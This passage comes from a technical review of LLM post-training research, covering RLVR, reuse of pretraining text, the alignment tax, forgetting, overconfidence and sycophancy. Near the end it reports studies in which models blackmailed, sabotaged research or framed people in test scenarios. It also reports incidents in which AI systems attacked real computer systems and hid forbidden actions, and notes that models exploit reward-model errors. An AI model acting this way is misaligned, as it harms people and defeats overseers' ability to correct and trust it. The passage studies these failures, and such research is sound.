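| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models in the third row carried out F and G perfectly when asked for each separately, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. They did learn from it after being given a hundred worked examples of F and G combined. Reinforcement learning also raised pass@64, from 18.0% to 48.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, so it did more than make frequent successes reliable.

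Gemma is an exception because it improved greatly despite solving none of the test problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

In these experiments, the ability to produce a complete solution predicted the outcome better than the separate skills did. The models in the second row improved even though they almost always failed to carry out G by itself. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to improve predictions. But the skills did make later examples more effective. After 100 worked combinations, every model that knew both operations could solve some problems, while the models that had learned only F still solved none.

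Adding a basic skill that a model lacks entirely can take a lot of training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites an earlier experiment on a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions. Teaching it afterwards to correct mistakes took roughly as much training as pretraining.

### Problems the model has never solved

RLVR gets no signal from problems that a model fails in every attempt. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, fill this gap with a little outside help. Their method repeats three steps:

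1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows what it can solve easily, rarely or not at all.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and the team fine-tunes the model on them.
3. The team runs GRPO on problems at a suitable level of difficulty.

After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than at the start, averaged over five models and three maths tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The models had failed 538 of the test problems in all 256 attempts, and after the curriculum they solved 226 of these. They no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before.

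Some of the 226 would probably have appeared in a second set of 256 attempts without any training. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only about 20% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. A poor prompt or a tight limit on response length could explain the gap, and part of the gain may come from the model adapting to those conditions. Still, ordinary RLVR under the same conditions didn't produce the same improvement.

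The teacher's solutions are the most likely reason for the difference. A few dozen solutions can't contain much mathematics, but like Qu's worked combinations, they can make a first success possible. Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The gain came from post-training as a whole, which included new information from another model, and not from reinforcement learning alone.

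### New compared with what?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Li and Liu, in their paper from May 2026, judge it by what a model can produce within a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. They distinguish four situations:

- The base model already shows the behaviour in ordinary use, and training makes it steadier.
- The behaviour is rare but appears with repeated sampling, and training makes it common.
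- Success requires a chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling practically never gets there. Search, rewards for intermediate steps or tools may make it reachable.
- The model has no way to produce the behaviour and needs new information, such as demonstrations or more pretraining.

Li and Liu say that training creates a capability only if it changes what the model can reach. By this definition, the training method alone doesn't determine whether an ability is new. Reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more common, while instruction tuning can create an ability if its examples come from a search or a stronger model. Li and Liu therefore recommend comparing reinforcement learning with instruction tuning that uses solutions selected by a checker rather than ordinary demonstrations. Their paper contains no experiments, but it helps explain why careful studies reach opposite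 conclusions.

Whether Gemma appeared to have the ability before reinforcement learning depended on how many attempts were sampled. With 64 attempts at each test problem, the ability appeared to be absent until reinforcement learning created it, but 64 attempts at each of 2,000 training problems revealed that the model already had it. Cai and colleagues calculate that even a model that fails 256 times in a row could have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 9% of the time, which is often enough for RLVR to make progress.

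The answer also depends on whether "ability" refers to complete solutions or to their parts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model combined familiar functions in a new way. Most hard maths problems are probably similar, since their solutions consist of individually familiar steps. The RLVR literature therefore shows some creation of abilities if new combinations count, but very little if only new steps do.

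For developers, the state of the model before reinforcement learning matters more than whether the result is called a new ability or a more reliable one. The evidence suggests that RLVR can extend a model's abilities if the model already has most of the necessary skills and occasionally combines them. If it never combines them, a few worked solutions may be enough to get RLVR started. If it lacks basic skills, it needs something closer to more pretraining. The order of the training stages may also matter. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints improved both pass@1 and scores at large $k$, while instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended only to make the models' output less varied.

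## Can the pretraining text itself be used again in post-training?

Large developers already have trillions of tokens of ordinary text, but checkable questions and good example responses are scarce by comparison. Developers can reuse the text in post-training by turning documents into requests and responses, or by making the prediction of existing text a reinforcement learning task. A simpler alternative to both is more pretraining on the same text.

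### Writing requests for existing answers

Many web pages would be good answers if somebody had asked the right question. A page about pruning roses, for example, answers "How do I prune a rose bush?" Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, had a language model supply the missing questions. They started with Meta's LLaMA base models, 3,200 human-written pairs of requests and responses, and 502,000 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. The method has four steps:

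1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the 3,200 pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the request from the response.
2. Have this copy write a request for each web passage.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on the pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate every new pair on a five-point scale.
4. Train the base model on the original pairs plus the best new ones, have the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

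Only about 42,000 of the 502,000 pairs passed the final selection, which was essential because adding more unselected pairs did not improve the model. Adding more selected pairs kept improving it, whereas adding Stack Exchange examples in the LIMA experiments had not helped.

GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-weight model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons. The figure was 63% for LIMA and 72% for Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the same source as the original 3,200 pairs. No stronger model wrote or rated any of the new data, so distillation can't explain the gain. But the passages came from ClueWeb, which is separate from LLaMA's pretraining text, so some of them may have been new to the model.

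The method probably added little knowledge. On MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, it raised the score from 54.8% to 59.0%, but the base model already scored 63.4% with five.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, used text from their models' own pretraining data. They worked with OLMo, MAP-Neo and Pythia, three open models whose pretraining data is public, and looked for subjects that were common in that data but rare in the instruction data. A program placed every text on a two-dimensional map, with similar texts close together. A pretraining document with few instruction examples nearby marked a gap. Many of these documents were code or scientific papers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, then wrote questions about the documents, discarded the poor questions and answered the rest with the relevant document provided.

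Adding these examples to the existing instruction data raised the average score by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia. The two smaller gains are weak evidence. More than half of MAP-Neo's gain came from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, where its score rose from 12.1% to 19.2%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model probably improved at giving answers in the right form without getting better at science.

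OLMo still gained 2.1 points when Liang and colleagues kept the training set at its original size, so the gain didn't come only from having more examples. Performance fell once the new examples made up more than about a tenth of the original set, perhaps because Qwen's answers were worse than the existing ones.

To test whether the gain was distillation from Qwen, Liang and colleagues replaced the original instruction data with more of Qwen's rewrites. OLMo's average then fell 0.6 points below its starting score, and they concluded that distillation was not the cause. But this only shows that the rewrites are a poor replacement for the original data. When added to that data, they could still help because of Qwen's knowledge. In the same test, OLMo's score on school maths problems rose by 14.1 points, which looks a lot like distillation from a model that is good at maths. A better control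 would have been to have OLMo rewrite the documents itself.

### Hiding a sentence and rewarding a good guess

Instruction data made from documents still teaches by imitation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, instead have the model reason about what comes next in a document. Their method, RLPT, works as follows:

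1. Filter text from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and online discussions, and split it into sentences.
2. Fine-tune the base model on some instruction data, so that it can follow the task's instructions. This is the "cold start".
3. Hide one sentence. In half of the task's two versions the model gets only the text before it, and in the other it also gets the sentence after it.
4. Have the model reason about the gap and write its prediction between two markers. It does this eight times for each hidden sentence.
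5. Ask a second language model, the judge, whether the prediction matches the real text in meaning. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
6. Update the model with GRPO, without a KL penalty.

At first, the judge compared each prediction with only the hidden sentence. This was too strict, because a sentence may contain anything from a single formula to a whole sub-proof, and the model often predicted several sentences' worth of content at once. The judge now gets several of the following sentences and accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of that passage. With this looser rule, responses became longer and maths scores rose further.

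The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The right baseline is the model after the cold start, because the original base model often failed to answer in the required form (it scored 3.7% on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles).

| Test | Cold start | RLPT | RLVR | RLPT, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.8 | 80.8 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.3 | 39.4 | – | – |
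| KOR-Bench | 50.7 | 56.7 | – | – |
| MATH-500 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

The largest gain on the general tests, 8.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, equals 16 of its 198 questions. The larger Qwen3-8B gained only 2.0 points there, or four questions. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 16.7% to 28.3%, but that took it from well below random guessing to just above it. All three models improved on MMLU-Pro, where the gains are smaller but measured on thousands of questions.

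On the two AIME maths exams, RLPT did almost as well as RLVR. Most of its advantage over the cold start disappeared once RLVR followed. Starting RLVR from the RLPT model instead of the cold start added 2.3 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AIME 2025, and the model that got both had also trained for longer. Pass@8 was 3.7 and 2.0 points higher, so RLPT did not make the model's solutions less varied, which RLVR often does.

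For the maths experiments, Li and colleagues also added curated questions and answers to the web text, and they don't report a run without this data. Predicting the next step of a worked solution is close to answering a question whose answer can be checked, so part of the maths gain may come from what is effectively ordinary RLVR.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the real text more probable

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper from NVIDIA, need no judge. Their model writes a reasoning passage $c$ before a token, and the reward is the amount by which this passage raises the log-probability of the token $x_t$ that actually comes next:

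$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar{p}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without reasoning. Suppose this copy gives the real token a probability of 0.2. A passage that raises the probability to 0.8 gets a reward of $\log 4$, or 1.39, while one that lowers it to 0.02 gets −2.30.

RLP samples 16 passages for each chosen token, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely. The document's text affects the weights only through the reward, because the model is not trained on the document's own tokens. Nearly every token gives some training signal, since one passage almost always helps a little more than another, whereas RLPT gets no signal from a sentence that the model never guesses.

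RLP takes far more computation per token of text than ordinary next-token prediction. In one comparison, Hatamizadeh and colleagues equalized the computation by giving next-token prediction 35 times as much text. The table shows average scores across maths and science tests for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on a collection of reasoning data.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
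| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, equal text | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, equal computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

RLP beat the equal-computation baseline by 5.3 points, which is good evidence that its gains don't come only from extra computation. It also reached 42.1% when the text was questions and answers from web pages.

As with RLPT, later training removed much of RLP's lead. In another experiment, with a billion tokens of general pretraining text, RLP was 5.2 points ahead of next-token prediction on the same text, but only 2.6 points ahead after identical instruction tuning and RLVR. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training, although the absolute lead halved. The comparison also favored RLP, which used much more computation on the same amount of text.

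They ran a tougher test on a model with 12 billion weights. They took a checkpoint of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano after 19.8 trillion tokens, applied RLP on 250 million tokens, and compared it with the same model after another 200 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, or 20 trillion in total. RLP scored 61.3% on average and the baseline 42.8%. After the same post-training, the scores were 68.1% and 65.3%, so the lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of this is explained by the baseline's MMLU score, which rose from 54.1% to 73.6% with post-training. This means the model already had much of the knowledge and RLP had mainly brought it out earlier. The baseline finished ahead on the science tests, by 66.9% to 64.8%, when the researchers averaged four sampled attempts.

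### More from the text, or more from another model?

These methods differ in how much they take from outside models. In Liang and colleagues' method, a model with 72 billion weights wrote every question and answer, so its own knowledge could easily enter the training data. RLP has no judge, while RLPT's judge compares each prediction with the real text and returns only a 0 or a 1, so it mostly needs to recognise a paraphrase. Much less outside knowledge can enter that way, although the paper doesn't name the judge, and a strong one could still reward predictions for reasons that a weak one would miss.

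*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) suggests that the judge isn't essential. It trained two copies of one model to reconstruct text, one with a sentence-level judge and the other with a program that matched tokens. The copy trained with token matching did slightly better on two AIME exams and GPQA-Diamond. If RLPT's gains came mainly from the judge's knowledge, one would expect the copy trained with the judge to do better.

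Both methods can still draw on other models through their data. RLPT uses outside input in its cold start, text filter and curated questions, and the reasoning collections used for RLP contain far more worked reasoning than typical web text. RLP's results on web pages are more reassuring, but even that text was in question-and-answer form.

Ordinary prose is harder to use, because many different sentences could come next. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, object that a real continuation is only a proxy for a correct answer. After "She opened the door and saw", a perfectly sensible prediction will almost always get no reward. In a proof, by contrast, the previous lines often leave only a few sensible next steps. The example of successful reasoning in the RLPT paper is of this sort, with the model completing the last line of a Fourier transform calculation. (Tan and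 colleagues propose a competing method, which trains on maths problems with checkable answers.)

Other researchers avoid the problem by converting documents into questions with clearer answers. *Golden Goose* (2026) turns web text that contains reasoning into tasks for RLVR. *ARES* (2026) turns a pretraining document into a self-contained question, a reference answer, and a weighted list of grading criteria. Converting the documents gives a better reward, but any model that writes the questions and criteria becomes another source of outside information.

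A fair test of RLPT would also have to count all the computation. For each hidden sentence, the model writes eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens. That is as many as 65,536 tokens of reasoning to learn from a sentence of perhaps 25, and the judge's work comes on top. The cold-start model got none of this extra training. A better experiment would start from one checkpoint and give each of these the same total computation:

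- RLPT on the web text alone, without curated questions;
- next-token prediction on the same web text, with as many passes as still help;
- RLVR on the curated questions alone.

All three models would then need the same instruction tuning and RLVR before the final tests, because much of the early lead disappeared at that stage in both papers. NVIDIA's two comparisons each meet some of these conditions, and Tencent's meet fewer.

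### Training on the same text again

The second item on that list can be a strong competitor. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text $D'$ that would be as useful as $U$ tokens repeated $R$ times after the first pass:

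$$D' = U + U R^* \left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

The constant $R^*$ came out at about 15. The value of repetition then grows as follows.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| 100 | 16.0 times |

By this formula, no number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original text. The formula leaves out that too many passes can, in practice, make a model worse, because the model memorises the training text and predicts new text less accurately.

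Newer work shows that the limit depends on how developers train. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation, worked best at 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions. With 200 million tokens, the full method reached a loss that their baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Running several models for every request takes a lot of computation, but a single model an eighth of the size, distilled from the group, kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. *q0* (2026) saves computation by combining snapshots from a single training run instead of separately trained models.

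The latest results, from October 2026, are in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), which trained models on a billion tokens and adjusted settings that developers normally choose for a single pass. With batches of a conventional size, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached its best loss, 3.124, after 8 passes. Smaller batches lowered this to 2.977 after 20 passes, probably because their noisier updates make memorisation harder. Min then joined the documents into new training sequences on every pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary, which lowered the loss to 2.946 after 32 passes. Together, these changes raised the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token by about a fifth, with no new text. A model with 153 million weights kept improving for 240 passes.

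These models and datasets are tiny by current standards, and adding chips cannot fully make up for the time the extra passes take. As an illustration only, Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would need about 214 passes, which would take more than 22 years on about 6,000 chips. A developer with a deadline would have to stop much earlier.

None of this work compares repetition with RLPT or RLP directly, but the 2023 formula allows a rough estimate for RLP. The equal-computation baseline for RLP processed 6 billion tokens, about 35 times RLP's 170 million. A developer who had only those 170 million tokens would have to make 35 passes over them to match the baseline, which by the formula would be worth about 2.5 billion fresh tokens. RLP's lead over plain repetition would therefore probably be larger than the 5.3 points in NVIDIA's test.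 Better settings for repeated training, such as Min's, would narrow that lead. The formula also describes models trained from scratch, which may respond to repetition differently from a finished base model.

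## What does post-training make worse, and where does it fail to carry over?

Post-training changes the same weights that hold everything a model learned in pretraining, so training that improves one skill can damage another. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse than plain GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses on other tasks when it is trained to behave as people want.

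### Reducing the alignment tax

Their remedy, continued training on pretraining text during RLHF, adds a third term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. The term penalizes changes to the model's weights that make ordinary text harder to predict, even if they raise the reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the performance losses without lowering labellers' ratings, but didn't remove them entirely. The smallest InstructGPT was still worse than its base model at translation.

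Developers can mix in text from earlier training only if they have it. Another remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. According to *FlipGuard* (2024), this gives a better trade-off between reward and alignment tax.

The measured size of the alignment tax depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues compared their model with plain GPT-3. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared a 3-billion-weight model before and after RLHF. That model had already been instruction-tuned before RLHF, so the comparison leaves out any damage from instruction tuning.

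Some models improve on standard tests after RLHF. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic's early RLHF experiments made small models worse on these tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved on nearly all of them, without any pretraining text mixed into the RLHF training. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI's largest model had 175 billion weights and still got worse on some tests.

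### Forgetting in models that are already tuned

Many companies now adapt a model that its developer has already post-trained. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a model loses when it is adapted. The study trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material mixed with general data. The training was instruction tuning on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000, or both in sequence. The study then compared each model with its starting version on 28 benchmarks.

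The table shows relative changes after instruction tuning on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Capability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | Unaffected |
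| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

The usual tests can miss such changes. After post-training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on an exam benchmark and on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Larger models were not consistently safer.

Some of these changes may not be losses. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and declining an incomplete request can be sensible. Thede and colleagues accept that some are trade-offs that depend on the application. The fall in coverage is harder to justify, because the shorter answers left out relevant material.

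In a comparison under matched training conditions, DPO did much less damage than instruction tuning, with an average drop of 2.7% compared with 12.7%. Applying DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the damage, reducing Llama's drop in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. One likely reason is that the DPO objective measures every change against the starting model, whereas instruction tuning pulls the model towards whatever text is in the dataset.

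Thede and colleagues tried several remedies on the mid-sized models. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data helped some capabilities and hurt others. Merging the tuned weights with the original ones and using LoRA with a small rank both reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less about law. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a form of instruction tuning that limits how far training can move the model. It reports that, in experiments on preference data, this method led to a smaller alignment tax than standard instruction tuning on maths, exam and science questions. Thede and colleagues did not test this method, so it may have the same trade-off.

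### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages this. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. But under a reward for correct answers, a model that samples A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right in 58% of cases ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always answers A is right in 70%. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, even though the evidence still supports A with a probability of only 0.7.

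The best-known case of RLHF making a model's confidence less reliable is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 after it. GPT-4's exam scores barely changed, so RLHF distorted the model's confidence without making it less knowledgeable.

More recently, Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16. The odds rose too little in the base models, by factors between 1.2 and 4, and too much in five of the six post-trained models, by factors from 39 to about 56,000.

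A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide a model's log-odds by a constant chosen on questions with known answers. This works well if the model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, but Laubrock's results suggest that it often isn't. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, a divisor of 3.8 would correct the reaction to one wording of the stated share but leave the model reacting only about half as strongly as it should to the other.

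### Less varied answers

Preference learning can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose two answers to a prompt start out equally likely, and people prefer the first in 52.5% of comparisons. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a reward difference of 0.1. With the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal solution makes the first answer $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or 148, times as likely as the second. Real training stops well short of that ratio but moves toward it, and the second answer becomes rare even though people preferred it in almost half of the comparisons.

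Instruction tuning can also narrow the output if the examples are all similar in form. Thede and colleagues found that it made answers shorter and more uniform in length. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the loss of variety lowers scores when a model gets many attempts at a question.

The simplest remedy for the lost variety is to sample with more randomness, but this wasn't enough in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Having the trained model generate a few of the tokens and the base model generate the rest kept more of the variety, but it requires running two models at once.

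### Teaching facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less reliable about facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) trained a Google model on factual questions and varied the share whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered correctly from pretraining. A plausible explanation is that training on unknown facts also teaches the model to state things its weights don't support.

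Gekhman and colleagues could avoid most of the damage by removing the examples that contained unknown facts, or by stopping training before the model had fitted them. Neither method helps a developer who needs the model to learn those facts.

In that case the format of the training data matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Claude models the contents of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained some models on documents about it and others on the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The models trained on documents recalled more and made up less. The researchers suspect that chat examples about unfamiliar facts can teach a model that the assistant invents things, while documents just add to what the model knows.

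### Agreeing with the user

RLHF can unintentionally produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. If raters sometimes prefer answers that confirm their own views, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training then makes agreement more common. DPO can have the same effect without a separate reward model, as it did in Olmo 3.

Targeted training can reduce sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy. Each agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and check the result on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved general ability. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed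 in up to eight hours, and they also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy once they can measure it, but weaker evidence that they can reduce failures for which nobody has built a test.

### Worse judgments from intact information

Laubrock's main experiment shows a different kind of loss, in which the model still has the information but uses it badly. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Probes on the models' internal states separated the AI-written texts from the originals well, but the models often failed to do so in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average.

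These tests score how well a model tells AI text from human text. Guessing at random scores 0, and a score of 1 means the model rates the AI text as more AI-like in 76% of random pairs of one AI text and one human text. Post-training lowered the score in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68, so it ranked about 68% of pairs correctly instead of 88%. On the newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B fell from −0.36 to −1.01, which means it detected a real difference between the texts but usually rated the human text as more AI-like.

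The average drop was similar when the question was worded differently, but individual results changed a lot, and many of the base models started close to chance. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models Laubrock traced most closely, the drop on the textbook summaries happened during instruction tuning, and preference learning added little to it.

On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship, although in this collection they were signs of human authorship. Adding 16 correctly labelled examples to the prompt reliably raised scores on the chats in 8 of 11 cases, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models wherever Laubrock compared the two.

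Fine-tuning on labelled news texts was a stronger remedy. It improved the model's answers on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on the chat messages, so that the model tended to label human text as AI and AI text as human. The model had learned from the labels which features mark AI text in newspapers, but the same features can mark human text in chats. Even a probe trained on the newspaper articles sorted the chats the wrong way round.

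### How far trained behaviour spreads

The same problem is more serious when the training is meant to make a model safe. Kutasov and colleagues studied it with fictional scenarios in which a model pursuing a goal has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios the model acts by itself with tools.

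The obvious fix was to train on similar scenarios in which the model behaves well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the tests after training on different data.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
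| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action had little effect, but adding the reasons for the action helped far more. The advice data worked just as well with less than 1/28 as much text, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

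The two approaches differed more clearly on a separate automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

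Claude had rewritten every response in the advice dataset to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of topic.

Another of their experiments suggests why safety training may fail to carry over. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that outside familiar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories dealt with blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

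*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents also affect what a model learns from later examples. Two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour. A set of examples usually fits more than one principle, and the documents seem to influence which one the model learns. These methods still depend on new text, although other models write it.

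Variety in the training tasks also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task, but scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster.

How well these techniques work outside tests is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized Claude models and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Anthropic has applied the techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. But seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (December 2026) still wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and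 other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

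## What do developers disclose about post-training?

Anthropic's experiments on safety training showed that details such as whether an example response includes reasons can matter a lot. Developers rarely publish such details about the models that most people use.

### What an outsider would need

To reproduce a model's post-training, or just to judge what it achieved, an outsider would need:

- the prompts and responses, which may include leaked test questions;
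- the preference data and the guidelines for labellers (InstructGPT's habit of hedging probably came from an instruction to reward humility);
- the reward models or checkers, because models learn to exploit their errors;
- the order of the stages, because the best instruction data depends on the training that follows;
- the compute for each stage, including failed runs;
- test results after each stage.

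Results for the finished model alone can be misleading. DPO raised Olmo 3 Think's chat score, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to the same level as after instruction tuning.

### Weights, methods and data

Developers who call a model "open" may have published its weights, the method they used to train it, or the training data.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it, fine-tune it and examine its internal states. Laubrock could swap internal states between base models and their post-trained versions because both sets of weights were public. But the weights don't show how a model was trained.

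When developers publish a method, other groups can try it on their own models, as many have done with GRPO. But written descriptions leave gaps. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, for example, gives inconsistent figures for the number of training questions, which anyone with the dataset could count.

Researchers can also search published data for test questions, or retrain a model without part of the data. Olmo 3's preference pairs are public, so other researchers studying why the model agreed with users more often after DPO could look into where the pairs came from.

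Training code contains settings that a paper may leave out, such as how the program averages the loss over tokens. Most developers keep their training code private. According to the AI Index Report 2026, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, or 84%, came without it.

### Four models compared

Developers publish a system card with a new model, mostly to report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the EU AI Act, adds some information about data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The table compares what these documents disclose about training with what DeepSeek and Ai2 have published. A dash means the training sections and the EU form give no information.

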